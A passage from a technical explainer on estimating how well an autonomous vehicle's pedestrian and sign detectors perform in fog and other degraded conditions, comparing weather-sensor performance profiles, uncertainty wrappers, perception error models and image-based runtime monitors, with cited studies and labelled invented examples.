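| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
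| 3 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.74 |

Combining readings this way assumes that their errors are independent. Five readings taken within one second sample nearly the same air through the same dirty lens, so together they give little more information than one. If the software treats them as five independent readings, it lowers its estimated probability of 50-metre visibility from 25% to 3% without good reason. The software also has to give old readings less weight as the car moves, because they come from fog that is now behind it.

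Repeated readings from a biased sensor increase confidence in a wrong prediction. Suppose that dirt on the receiver makes a forward-scatter sensor report twice the true visibility, so it keeps reading 100 metres in 50-metre fog. After five readings, the software predicts a recall of 0.74 with high confidence, while the true recall is 0.40. Becker and colleagues found a similar limit in their monitor. Combining 32 images taken in the same condition reduced their average error from 0.0534 to 0.0439, but using every available image reduced it only to 0.0435 because the remaining error was systematic.

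The calculation can allow for a fault of this kind. If developers assume a 5% chance that the sensor is reporting double the true visibility, the probability that visibility is really 50 metres settles at about 5%, however many times the sensor reads 100 metres. The choice of 5% is a judgement, but leaving out the possibility of a fault means assuming that the sensor is never biased.

The system may also use the probabilities without averaging them. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) describes a car that follows another at a safe distance and must estimate how well the leading car's tyres grip the road. In one design, the software picks a value that keeps the chance of a dangerous error within a fixed limit. In another, the limit depends on the situation, since a collision at low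 speed does less harm. In the fog example, with a limit of 10%, the software would have to assume 50 metres after one reading but could assume 100 metres after three.

### Uncertainty wrappers

The formula needs a profile and a separate description of the sensor's errors. Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German institute for software engineering, combine the two by counting how often the model is wrong for each kind of reading. Their uncertainty wrapper is software that surrounds a finished perception model. The wrapper uses additional data, such as rainfall and location, to put an upper limit on the probability that each output is wrong. Kläs and Sembach introduced the idea in 2019, with traffic-sign recognition as the example.

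The wrapper separates three sources of error. The model makes some mistakes even on good pictures. Rain, darkness and dirty lenses cause more. The third source is use outside the intended scope, such as using a model in France after testing it on German signs.

Kläs gives a reason for keeping this calculation outside the model. A model trained only to identify signs tends to discard the information that a picture is blurred, because that information doesn't help identify the sign, even though it is very useful for judging how far to trust the result.

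Developers build a wrapper in four steps:

1. They choose quality factors, which are measurable conditions that could affect accuracy. A rain sensor might measure one factor, and a neural network trained to recognise rain could supply the same one.
2. They run the model on labelled pictures and train a decision tree to predict its errors. The tree asks a series of questions, such as whether rainfall is above 5 mm/h, and sorts the pictures into groups, or leaves, with similar error rates.
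3. They sort a fresh set of pictures, representative of real use, with the same tree and count the errors in each leaf.
4. They replace each leaf's observed error rate with an upper bound at a chosen confidence level, often 99.9% or 99.99%.

The bound depends on the number of pictures as well as the number of errors. A leaf with 100 errors in 2,000 pictures has an observed error rate of 5% and, at 99.9% confidence, a bound of about 7%. A leaf with 10 errors in 200 pictures has the same observed rate, but its bound is about 12%. Developers merge leaves that contain too few pictures.

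Kläs and Jöckel, in *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, illustrate the output with a sign that the model reads as a 50 km/h limit. At a location in Germany, the chance of error is below 0.2% when the rain sensor reads zero and below 1.7% in rain of 7 mm/h. At a location in New York, the upper bound is 100% because nobody has tested the model there. All three bounds hold at 99.99% confidence. For the 0.2% bound, a decision-tree leaf would need about 4,600 pictures with no errors.

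If the fresh pictures come with readings from the car's own sensors, the error rate in each leaf already includes the effect of sensor error. It directly estimates 1 − E[a|z], with similar readings grouped together, so developers don't have to describe the sensor separately. But the estimate holds only for that sensor and that mix of weather. A manufacturer that changes its rain sensor has to collect labelled pictures again, whereas with the averaging formula it would only need to compare the new sensor with a reference instrument.

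Conformal prediction also gives a statistical guarantee, by returning a set of answers, such as "50 or 60 km/h", that contains the right one with a chosen probability. In *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) compared conformal prediction with the uncertainty wrapper. They found that the wrapper gave the most reliable estimates for a single answer, while combining the two methods worked best for sets. A system deciding whether to trust one output needs the single-answer estimate.

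### The chance of being outside the scope

The separate scope model estimates the probability that the system is somewhere its makers never intended. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, combine this with the error rate from testing:

p(unsafe) ≤ p(error in scope)·(1 − p(out)) + p(out)

The last term counts every output outside the scope as wrong. This is deliberately pessimistic, because no test set can represent every way of being outside the scope.

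Their example is a stop-sign recogniser that may miss at most 0.2% of signs without a warning. If it is never used outside its scope, a test on 100,000 pictures must produce fewer than 149 misses to show this with 99.99% confidence. If 0.05% of use is out of scope, that takes up a quarter of the allowance, so testing must establish an error bound of 0.15% instead.

Kläs and colleagues show how a GPS check can loosen the required bound. If half of the out-of-scope cases occur abroad and GPS catches 99% of those, the undetected share falls to about 0.025% and the bound loosens to about 0.175%. They also recommend more sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar input, but think it questionable to include them in the calculation, because nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar input to test them on.

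### Hard boundaries between leaves

A decision tree splits a continuous quantity at fixed points. If it splits pedestrians by distance at 15 metres, its estimate can jump between 14.9 and 15.1 metres, although the detector performs almost equally well at both. Near the split, a little sensor noise could switch a warning on and off.

Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) tested five smoother replacements in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*. They used YOLOv3 on simulated pedestrians up to 25 metres away, in weather drawn from ten years of German records. They evaluated the estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted chance of an error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for a correct result). Lower is better, and an estimator that always gave the overall error rate would have scored 0.203.

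| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.119 |
| Decision tree | 0.122 |
| Fuzzy decision tree | 0.136 |
| Fuzzy random forest | 0.138 |
| Soft decision tree | 0.162 |
| Several soft trees, averaged | 0.163 |

The fuzzy and soft trees send a borderline case down both branches with different weights. They removed the jumps but predicted errors less well. The random forest scored slightly better than the single tree, but it reduced the jumps less and underestimated the risk far more often (0.059 on the study's measure of overconfidence, against less than 0.000001 for the single tree).

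That measure may exaggerate the difference because it compares each predicted value with the error rate among the pictures that received that value. A single tree produces only a few values, so these groups are large. A smoothed method can give almost every picture its own value, and a group of one picture has an error rate of 0 or 1. The soft tree's results fit this explanation, since almost its entire score (0.16238 of 0.16239) counts as poor calibration. Even so, developers would have to show that a random forest's estimates are safe before using one, while the single tree's bounds come with that evidence.

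The averaging formula can also smooth the jump in predicted error between leaves. Suppose that the error rate is 12% in a leaf for visibilities below 100 metres and 5% in the leaf above it, and that the sensor's error has a standard deviation of 10 metres. Weighting the two leaves by their probabilities gives 8.8% at a reading of 99 metres and 8.2% at 101, instead of 12% and 5%. This works if developers sorted the calibration pictures by true visibility. If they sorted them by the sensor's readings, the leaves' error rates already reflect the sensor's errors, and averaging would count those errors twice.

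Gerber and colleagues took the weather values straight from the simulator, so their study doesn't test how well a wrapper performs when a real sensor's readings are wrong.

### What the average doesn't say about one pedestrian

An expected recall of 0.70 means the detector would find about 70% of pedestrians like those in the test photographs, in weather like this. The chance of detecting a particular pedestrian may differ, because that person may be far away, partly hidden or dressed in grey. In one clear-weather simulation in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, the software recognised a stop sign late because something partly blocked the view, and the delay was potentially unsafe at 30 miles an hour. A weather profile would have predicted good accuracy in that simulation.

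Recall also isn't the probability that the detector's current output is right. If it reports a pedestrian, that probability is the precision. If it reports nothing, the chance that it has missed somebody depends partly on how often people are there. Suppose that recall is 0.70 and there are no false reports. On a motorway where one frame in 1,000 has a pedestrian ahead, an empty output is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. At a school crossing where half of the frames have somebody ahead, it is wrong 23% of the time. The same expected recall could therefore justify very different speeds in the two places.

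The wrapper's bounds have the same limitation. A bound of 1.7% applies to all the pictures in a leaf taken together, but some kinds of picture in it may be much harder than others.

Averages are a particular problem when a car relies on many frames of the same person. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* argues that misses persist because detection depends mainly on hidden features of the object and its surroundings, which change slowly. *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion for robots, whose successive pictures share the same environment. *The missing link* (2021) treats position errors caused by rain or snow as independent from frame to frame, but those caused by the reflective surface of an oncoming car as persistent. Errors caused by fog are probably persistent too, since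 fog changes little in the thirtieth of a second between frames.

In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tested majority voting on series of ten pictures taken as a car approached a traffic sign. They added rain, haze, dirt and other disturbances to real photographs, in combinations based on German weather records. The model misread 7.89% of the pictures. When each result was a majority vote over the pictures so far, the error rate fell to 5.57% on average and to 3.69% by the tenth picture. If the errors had been independent, a vote over ten pictures would have removed nearly all of them.

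They then compared ways to estimate the uncertainty of the vote. Multiplying the separate error probabilities, which assumes the errors are independent, made the estimates far too confident. Taking the highest probability in the series was safe but too pessimistic to be very useful. The best method gave the decision tree facts about the series, such as the share of pictures that agreed with the current vote. It had a Brier score of 0.036, compared with 0.049 for multiplication, and showed no measurable overconfidence. For 65.9% of cases, it gave an error bound of 0.72% at 99.9% confidence.

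The 0.72% bound may be too low, because the calibration pictures are not independent either. They show only 392 series, each repeated 28 times with different disturbances. Even if the model had made no mistakes on 392 independent signs, the bound at 99.9% confidence would be 1.7%. The 28 versions add some information about weather, so the right bound probably lies between these two figures.

### Perception error models

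A planner that decides when to brake needs an estimate of how long the detector is likely to miss a person. A perception error model provides this by imitating the mistakes of the whole sensing system. In a simulator, the model takes the true positions of all objects and returns what the car would have perceived, with some objects missing and others misplaced. Developers can then run thousands of simulated drives without generating camera images.

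*Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) divides a perception error model into three parts, which describe how errors vary over time, with position around the car, and with surroundings such as light or fog density. Developers can treat fog density as a continuous variable or fit a separate model for each range of densities.

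The time component can be a two-state Markov chain, in which the detector's chance of missing an object depends only on whether it missed the object in the previous frame. Two chains with the same recall can produce long runs of misses at very different rates. Salvi and colleagues describe a system in which the tracking software loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more make a crash unavoidable. With a recall of 0.75 and independent misses, the chance of 14 misses in a row is 0.25¹⁴, or about 1 in 270 million. With the same recall but an 80% chance of a miss after a miss, it is 0.25 × 0.8¹³, or about 1 in 73.

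The uncertain fog reading matters much more for these long gaps than for recall. Suppose, again with invented figures, that misses become more persistent as the fog thickens:

| True visibility | Probability | Recall | Chance of a miss after a miss | Chance of 14 misses in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.001% |
| 100 m | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.4% |
| 50 m | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 31% |

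Looking up the chance of a dangerous 14-frame gap at 100 metres gives 1.4%, while averaging over the three visibilities gives 8.4%, six times as high. Averaging lowers the expected recall by only 0.05. Nearly all of the increase in the chance of a gap comes from the one in four chance that visibility is 50 metres. A system that has to act on gaps should therefore average the chance of a gap, because it can't work that out from the expected recall.

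Piazzoni and colleagues tested how much gaps in detection matter by simulating a car that follows another vehicle to a red light. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75% and then levelled off. The length of the longest gap had a much stronger effect, and the car could avoid a collision at a low detection rate if the gaps were short. In a second scenario, with a pedestrian crossing the road, frequent short gaps were also dangerous. The tracking software had to start again each time it lost the pedestrian, so it couldn't estimate their speed and the car didn't brake. The error patterns in these experiments were made up and didn't vary with fog.

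Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, fitted a model to real data instead. They ran open-source driving software on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 short recorded drives, and compared its output with the labelled positions. They divided the area around the car into rings 10 metres deep and sectors 30° wide, with four levels of visibility for objects partly hidden behind others, and fitted a separate Markov chain to each combination. Where a combination had little data, they also used data from neighbouring ones. Developers could do the same with levels of fog, for which video is scarce. However, the labels in nuScenes are half a second apart, so a chain fitted to them can't describe changes over shorter intervals.

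They then ran the model in a simulator 500 times for each combination of sensors and traffic scene. When a pedestrian stepped into the road, the camera-only car came within a metre of them in 99.2% of runs, while the cars with lidar never did. The camera detected the pedestrian about as often as the lidar did, but it misjudged the pedestrian's position. A profile of recall alone would not have shown this difference, so it may be worth measuring a camera's position error against fog as well.

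Engineers can also use these models to design the controller. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) represents perception as two kinds of error, missed detections and measurement noise, so its analysis can cover the whole loop from sensor to steering without a model of the neural network.

### Checking predictions against labelled drives

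Nobody can check a single prediction of 0.70, because the detector either finds a given pedestrian or misses them. As Kläs notes, such estimates can only be judged in sets. For a fog profile, the check could work like this:

1. Drivers take the car out in varied weather, with its normal sensors, and record the camera frames and the visibility readings.
2. Software calculates the expected recall for each moment from the readings alone.
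3. People label the pedestrians in the frames, and testers count how many the detector found.
4. Testers group the sightings by predicted recall and compare each prediction with the result.

An invented set of results might be:

| Predicted recall | Drives | Sightings | Found | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 30 | 1,500 | 1,320 | 0.88 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 1,000 | 690 | 0.69 |
| 0.55 | 10 | 500 | 190 | 0.38 |

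In the second row, the predicted recall of 0.75 is higher than the measured recall, but the difference could be chance. Sightings from the same drive share the same fog, light and often the same people, so they aren't independent. With 50 sightings per drive and a correlation of 0.1 between them, 1,000 sightings carry as much information as about 170 independent ones. The 95% confidence interval is then 0.62 to 0.76, which includes the prediction. If the sightings were independent, it would be 0.66 to 0.72, which doesn't. In the third row, the wider interval of about 0.28 to 0.48 still excludes the predicted 0.55, so the system does overestimate recall in thick fog.

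Testers can get such intervals without guessing the correlation by resampling whole drives. Becker and colleagues did something similar with photographs, keeping all altered versions of a picture together. Gerber and colleagues also made sure that no simulated sequence had pictures in both the calibration set and the evaluation set. If frames from one drive appear in both sets, the check will make the predictions look better than they are.

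The predictions have to be right in each group and differ between conditions, and the Brier score measures both. A system that always predicted the overall recall would match the overall result perfectly but be useless as a warning. Testers should also compare predictions with results separately for day and night and for near and distant pedestrians, because an estimate that is too high at night and too low by day can look correct overall.

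The labels need checking too. In the stop-sign example, Kläs and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of the labels are wrong, the number of misses allowed in 100,000 pictures falls from under 149 to under 64. They assume the worst case, in which every wrong label hides a real failure. This may be close to the truth in fog, because the people labellers can't see are often the ones the detector misses. Leaving those people out of the count makes the measured recall too high. Testers could avoid this by asking volunteers to walk the route with accurate GPS receivers, which record each person's position even when they aren't visible in the picture.

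## Inferring accuracy from the image itself

A system can also predict a detector's accuracy from the camera image, or from the signals the image produces inside the detector, without estimating the weather. This approach needs no extra sensor, and it can respond to motion blur or a film on the lens.

### Three questions about a picture

Monitors that work from the image try to answer different questions, and Becker and colleagues separate three of them:

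- Is this picture unlike the ones the model learned from?
- Can the system rely on this particular output?
- How well is the detector working in the present conditions?

An image's similarity to the training data and the detector's confidence scores can both be poor guides to how many people it finds. A street in light fog may look unlike any training picture, yet the detector may still find nearly everyone in it. On a clear day, in a familiar scene, it may miss a man in a dark coat against a dark wall. Confidence scores don't account for missed people because the detector scores only the boxes it reports. In fog, every reported box may be correct while the detector misses four people in ten.

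*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors for software that finds the runway in camera pictures from landing aircraft. One monitor used only the input picture. It measured brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and entropy (how varied the pixel values are), and rejected any picture with an extreme value. Another monitor used signals inside the detector and rejected pictures whose signals fell outside the range recorded for correct detections.

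They added three strengths of artificial fog to 2,212 test pictures. A picture counted as an error if the detector missed the runway or reported a false one. Their figures give these shares:

| Fog | Pictures with an error | Input monitor: errors caught | Input monitor: correct results rejected | Model monitor: errors caught | Model monitor: correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 24% | 37% | 41% | 21% | 10% |
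| Medium | 26% | 76% | 79% | 22% | 12% |
| Thick | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |

The input monitor detected fog well but was useless for separating wrong results from right ones. In light and medium fog, it rejected a larger share of the correct results than of the errors. The model monitor rejected errors about twice as often as correct results, but it still let through roughly three-quarters of the errors. Neither monitor could have shown the pilot that the detector was now wrong on 29% of pictures, up from 20% without fog. A performance profile gives that kind of number, so its closest alternative is a monitor that estimates accuracy in the current conditions.

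### Estimating accuracy without labels

Researchers first tried to estimate a model's accuracy on whole sets of pictures. For example, a company might have 10,000 new, unlabelled photographs from a foggy region. Becker and colleagues describe two early approaches, both for image classifiers.

AutoEval (Deng and Zheng, 2021) makes many altered copies of one labelled set. The developers measure the classifier's accuracy on each copy and fit a formula that predicts accuracy from statistics of the classifier's internal features. They can then apply the formula to the unlabelled photographs.

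Average thresholded confidence, published by Garg and colleagues in 2022, uses only the classifier's confidence. Suppose the classifier is right on 90% of labelled clear pictures. The developers find the confidence value that 90% of those pictures exceed, say 0.62. If 70% of the foggy pictures exceed 0.62, they predict 70% accuracy in fog.

The confidence method works if confidence falls in step with accuracy, which may not happen in unfamiliar conditions. The review article *Object Detection in Computer Vision* notes that most detectors are overconfident on inputs unlike their training data. If the classifier's confidence stays high while it misreads signs in fog, the predicted accuracy will be too high.

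Both methods also need many pictures from the same condition. A car could collect 300 frames in ten seconds, but it might drive into a fog bank halfway through. Later methods for object detectors use other clues, such as how much the detections change when the picture changes slightly. One of them, ROMA (2023), predicts accuracy during operation to choose between detectors. Becker and colleagues point out that these methods return a single score, which doesn't show how recall and false alarms would change at a different confidence threshold.

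### Behaviour oracles

A behaviour oracle is a second model that looks at the input and predicts how the main model will perform on it. Langford (2022), in *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, describes a way to train one on simulated bad weather:

1. The developer lists the settings of the simulated weather. For rain, these might be the angle of the streaks (45° to 135°), their density and their intensity.
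2. The developer defines categories of behaviour, such as "likely to miss objects", "likely to miss pedestrians" and "likely to succeed", using limits on recall.
3. A search program tries many settings, runs the detector on altered pictures and collects settings for each category. It favours settings that differ from those it has already collected.
4. A neural network learns from these pictures to predict the category.

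The search in the third step matters because random settings may rarely produce the failures of interest. If only 2% of random rain settings make the detector miss pedestrians but not other objects, 1,000 random settings would give about 20 examples of that failure. Langford tested the method on a detector for road scenes, with simulated rain, fog and poor lighting. The search produced balanced training sets, and the resulting oracles were at least as accurate as those trained on random settings, despite using fewer examples. *MoDALAS*, by Langford, Chan and colleagues, builds the idea into a framework intended to ensure that a system uses its learned components only in conditions like those in which they were validated.

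This kind of oracle outputs a category, so a system can't use it to distinguish a recall of 0.78 from one of 0.45 if both count as failure. It also covers only weather that its developers simulated. Salvi and colleagues add that the oracle is itself a black box, so engineers who don't trust the detector have a second network to explain.

Their own monitor combines the weather-based and image-based approaches by learning readable rules from weather and scene labels and from image measurements such as brightness and contrast. The rules sorted BDD100K pictures into ten groups and marked two as unreliable, one of which was dark, low-contrast city streets on clear nights.

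The rules were easy to read but caught few errors. Salvi and colleagues tested the monitor on misses that could lead to hitting a stopped car, which occurred in about 5 of every 1,000 pictures. It caught none of them and wrongly rejected 3% of pictures. A neural network caught most of the dangerous misses but wrongly rejected 77% of pictures. Salvi and colleagues argue that little was left to catch because they had already excluded the unreliable conditions. They may be right, but the test gives no evidence that the monitor adds safety.

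### Predicting the whole accuracy curve from one picture

Detector Operating Behavior Inference (DOBI), the method of Becker and colleagues, predicts recall, precision and false alarms at every confidence threshold from a single unlabelled picture. They tested it on YOLOv10-Nano, a small detector, looking only for people. The pictures came from COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs. They built the monitor in four steps:

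1. They applied 17 artificial degradations to 7,836 labelled photographs, including noise, blur, fog, snow, low contrast and heavy compression. With three strengths of each and the clear original, every photograph had 52 versions.
2. They ran the unchanged detector on all of them and measured its recall, precision and false positives at every threshold. They pooled the three strengths, which gave one set of curves for each degradation and one for clear pictures, 18 in all.
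3. They trained a small neural network on the detector's internal features. For each picture, the network had to reproduce the curves of the group that the picture belonged to.
4. In use, the detector processes a new picture as normal, and the small network converts the same features into predicted curves.

Every foggy training picture has the same target, so the monitor learns the same kind of average that a performance profile gives. It learns how often the detector misses people in similar pictures, not whether it will miss the particular person in front of the camera. The results confirm this, since choosing one threshold for each degradation worked as well as choosing a new one for every picture.

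The monitor's predicted precision-recall curves differed from the real ones by an average of 0.054 on 1,650 new photographs and their degraded versions, compared with 0.128 when the same average curve was predicted for every picture. For curves of recall against false positives per image, the error fell from 0.129 to 0.034. If the errors were similar in a car, a system that requires a recall of 0.80 would need the predicted recall to be at least several hundredths higher before it could rely on the prediction.

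Confidence scores alone were much less informative. A version of the monitor that used 41 statistics of the detector's scores had an average curve error of 0.109, compared with 0.044 for the monitor with internal features and 0.121 for the fixed average curve.

### Choosing a better threshold

Becker and colleagues then used the predicted curves to choose the detector's threshold. Degraded pictures lower the scores of real people, so a lower threshold recovers some of them. The best threshold was 0.27 for clear pictures but 0.08 for glass blur, which resembles a view through frosted glass. They judged the choice by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R):

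| How the threshold was chosen | Average F1 | False positives per image |
|---|---|---|
| Best for clear pictures | 0.6407 | 0.148 |
| One threshold based on the average curve | 0.6536 | 0.285 |
| Monitor, from one picture | 0.6604 | 0.327 |
| Stored threshold for the true degradation | 0.6604 | 0.344 |
| Best possible for each degradation | 0.6620 | 0.324 |

The monitor raised F1 by 0.0197 over the clear-picture threshold and did as well as a system that was told the true degradation. A single lower threshold for all conditions gained 0.0129, about two-thirds as much, without a monitor. The monitor's gain came entirely from finding more people, with recall rising from 0.512 to 0.566. Precision fell from 0.888 to 0.799 and false positives more than doubled, so a car that brakes for false pedestrians might be worse off despite the higher F1.

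A developer can instead set a limit on false alarms and seek the highest recall within it. With a limit of 0.1 false positives per image, relying on the monitor's raw predictions led to too many false positives in about 10 of the 18 conditions. Becker and colleagues then added a safety margin based on labelled validation images, which kept false positives within the limit in all 18. Recall was 0.462, compared with 0.438 for a cautious fixed threshold. They warn that the margin doesn't guarantee the limit will be met in conditions they didn't test.

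Predicted precision needs even more care, because it depends on how many people are about. If there are ρ people per picture on average, then

precision = ρ × recall / (ρ × recall + false positives per image)

The training photographs had about 2.2 people each. A detector with a recall of 0.566 and 0.327 false positives per image has a precision of 0.79 on such photographs. The same detector would have a precision of 0.15 on a road with one person in every ten pictures, but the monitor would still predict about 0.79 if the picture quality looked the same.

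### Fog and other difficult cases

Fog was one of the few conditions in which the monitor lowered F1. The artificial fog itself reduced F1 only from 0.862 to 0.810, and the best threshold in fog (0.277) was almost the same as in clear air (0.272). The monitor set the threshold to 0.220 on average, which added too many false positives for the extra detections to offset, so F1 fell, though only by 0.004. The fog results therefore provide no evidence that adapting the threshold helps. Unlike real fog, the artificial fog also has the same effect at every distance.

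The monitor might also meet a degradation that its developers never simulated. To test this, Becker and colleagues left one type out of training at a time and measured the precision-recall error on that type:

| Type left out | Monitor trained without it | Same average curve for every picture | Monitor trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.085 | 0.229 | 0.062 |
| Fog | 0.098 | 0.181 | 0.054 |
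| Glass blur | 0.161 | 0.099 | 0.051 |

The monitor did much better on fog than the average curve even when its training included no fog, perhaps because fog somewhat resembles low contrast, which was in its training data. On glass blur, it did worse than a prediction that ignored the image. The monitor's output does not distinguish these cases. Each row comes from a single training run, so the exact figures could change.

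Image-based predictors also had trouble with new strengths of a familiar degradation. Becker and colleagues trained several of them on strengths 3 and 5 and tested them on strength 4, where their average curve errors were between 0.078 and 0.099. Averaging the stored curves at strengths 3 and 5 for the true type of degradation gave an error of only 0.031. This is the same calculation as reading a performance profile between two tested levels with a perfect sensor. On this test, knowing the condition gave less than half the error of inferring it from the image.

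They also compared the monitor with a stored lookup that uses the same features. The lookup estimates the probability that a picture belongs to each tested condition and averages the stored curves with those probabilities, much like the formula for expected accuracy. For this comparison they varied the strengths continuously, combined degradations in pairs and tested 710 new conditions:

| New conditions | Monitor's curve error | Lookup's curve error |
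|---|---|---|
| New strengths of one degradation | 0.045 | 0.038 |
| New strengths of pairs seen in training | 0.077 | 0.078 |
| Pairs never combined in training | 0.081 | 0.087 |

The lookup was better for single degradations, because a stored curve was always nearby. The monitor was better on average for pairs, although it was more accurate on only 46% of the 650 combinations. It made large errors on 13% of them, compared with 18% for the lookup. For a safety system, avoiding large errors is probably worth a slightly worse typical result. A version of the monitor that predicted the curves at 16 thresholds instead of 32 did worse than the lookup on the same combinations.

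### Real driving scenes

Becker and colleagues also tried the method on BDD100K, where the weather is real but the labels only name it, with words such as "rainy", and don't give its strength. They first checked how much each condition changed the detector's curves for vehicles. Daytime rain, snow and overcast skies changed the curves by 0.41 to 0.50 on their distance scale, about as much as two samples of the same condition could differ (0.44). Night changed them by 1.8 to 2.4. Fog seemed to change them a good deal, but the evidence is only 143 pictures.

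They therefore trained the monitor on six combinations of place (city street, highway or residential street) and time (day or night). The table gives the average of two curve errors, precision-recall and recall against false positives:

| Prediction based on | Vehicles | People |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same average curve) | 0.068 | 0.059 |
| Picture brightness only | 0.037 | 0.041 |
| DOBI monitor | 0.031 | 0.036 |
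| Lookup with probabilities | 0.024 | 0.030 |
| Stored curve for the true place and time | 0.007 | 0.012 |

Most of the improvement came from brightness, which any camera can measure. Compared with a fixed threshold, the monitor's threshold raised F1 by only 0.005 for vehicles and 0.006 for people. The results for people cover only three of the six combinations, because the others had too few people to test. On city streets at night, the monitor's error for people was 0.037, higher than the average curve's 0.021. For 46% of those pictures, the monitor's prediction was closest to the curve for a highway by day.

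Becker and colleagues treat the last row of the table as an ideal that no image-based monitor could use in practice because it requires the true place and time, but a car with a clock and a map usually has both. For these conditions, a simple lookup based on outside information would have had about a third of the monitor's error for people and less than a quarter for vehicles. Rain and fog are harder to measure than the time of day, so a poor weather sensor would reduce this advantage.

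### Weather readings compared with image-based monitors

A weather sensor has the advantage of being independent of the camera. An image-based monitor uses the same picture as the detector, so a frozen camera image can mislead both. Visibility estimates from that camera have the same common-cause problem. The loss of information about picture quality that Kläs warned of seems less serious here, because a classifier that Becker and colleagues trained on the detector's features identified the right condition out of 18 for 76% of pictures.

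Weather readings are also easier to explain and check. An engineer can compare a visibility of 125 metres with a reference instrument, write it into a safety document and tell the driver that the fog is too thick. A predicted recall of 0.62 from internal features doesn't identify the cause, so the driver wouldn't know whether to slow down, clean the camera or wait for daylight. Still, predicted recall translates more directly into action than a score for how unusual the picture is. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* argues that such scores become useful only when the system links them to a response, such as a lower speed or a longer following distance.

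The image-based monitor reduces the hardware needed but not the testing. DOBI needed about 407,000 altered training pictures with labels, and a fog profile needs much the same kind of work. After a detector update, developers have to repeat the measurements with either method, and with DOBI they also have to retrain and retest the monitor. When Becker and colleagues repeated the study with two larger detectors, the curve predictions improved by similar amounts, but a new fault appeared with one of them. On pixelated pictures, the monitor chose a threshold of zero more than 99% of the time, which led to about 1.8 false positives per image. The monitor also needs access to the detector's internal features, which a supplier may not provide.

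Image-based monitors do better on conditions that no weather sensor measures. Dirt on the lens, poor focus and a low sun all change the image, and a monitor trained on similar effects can lower its predicted accuracy. But the glass-blur result shows that it may be badly wrong about an effect it hasn't seen. A visibility profile doesn't account for a blurred lens, but it makes it easy to tell when visibility is below the tested range.

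### Using both

Combining the two approaches helps most when one measures something the other can't. A clock can correct the monitor by ruling out the daytime curves for a city street at night, and the monitor can correct the weather-based prediction when the problem is in the camera. As with two visibility sensors, the cautious rule is to act on the lower prediction. If a visibility meter reads 80 metres and the monitor predicts a recall of 0.88, the car should still slow down, because the monitor was trained on artificial fog and may not recognise real fog.

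A second monitor adds false alarms and can look more useful than it is. In the runway tests, Dario and colleagues also used a monitor that rejected pictures taken outside the declared range of aircraft positions and angles. On pictures without added fog, this range monitor caught errors on 4.6% of all pictures, the model monitor on 4.0%, and the two together on 7.4%. Dario and colleagues take this as a sign that the monitors complement each other.

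The position monitor rejected 20.5% of the pictures, and the detector was wrong on 20.2% of all of them. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors on about 4.1% of all pictures, so the position monitor did little better than chance. The model monitor did clearly better than chance, which would have caught errors on about 2.1% of all pictures at its rejection rate of 10.6%. A position limit declared in advance is a weaker test than a measured fog profile, so a weather-based monitor could do better than the position monitor did.

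Developers can check whether the image adds anything to the visibility reading by putting both the reading and the monitor's prediction into an uncertainty wrapper, which counts the detector's errors for each kind of reading. The wrapper's decision tree could split on whether visibility is below 100 metres and whether the monitor's predicted recall is below 0.70. The monitor is worth keeping if pictures with the same visibility have clearly different error rates depending on its prediction. If the error rates are the same, it would only add false alarms.

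## Deciding when the system is outside its operating envelope

A system can raise two kinds of flag. An accuracy flag means the expected accuracy is below the requirement. A coverage flag means nobody has tested the model in the present conditions, so the profile has no accuracy to look up. The made-up detector, which needs a recall of 0.80, would raise an accuracy flag at a visibility of 110 metres and a coverage flag at 30 metres, where the fog is thicker than in any of its tests.

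The car may respond to accuracy flags and coverage flags in the same way, but its log should record which one occurred, because the remedies differ. An accuracy flag calls for a better detector or more cautious driving. More testing can remove a coverage flag without any change to the detector, or it can show that the detector is too inaccurate in those conditions and that the flag should be an accuracy flag.

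### Beyond the end of the curve

Extending the curve below the tested range, instead of raising a coverage flag, can keep a car driving when its detector's recall is too low. Suppose that the required recall is only 0.70 and that testing stopped at 100 metres visibility. A straight line through the last two results, 0.86 at 200 metres and 0.78 at 100, gives 0.74 at 50 metres, so the car would keep driving even though the detector's real recall there is 0.45.

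Recall can drop suddenly because fog reduces contrast exponentially, and many pedestrians may become too faint for the detector at about the same fog density. Between two tested fog levels, the measurements on either side usually limit the error in estimated recall, but beyond the densest tested level, recall could be anywhere between the last measured value and zero.

If testing stops while the model is still doing well, the car has to raise a flag in denser fog that the model might have handled. Testers can avoid this by adding fog until the model clearly fails. Once they have measured a recall of 0.45 at 50 metres of visibility, they hardly need to test at 30 metres to know that the flag should be up.

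### Conditions tested separately but never together

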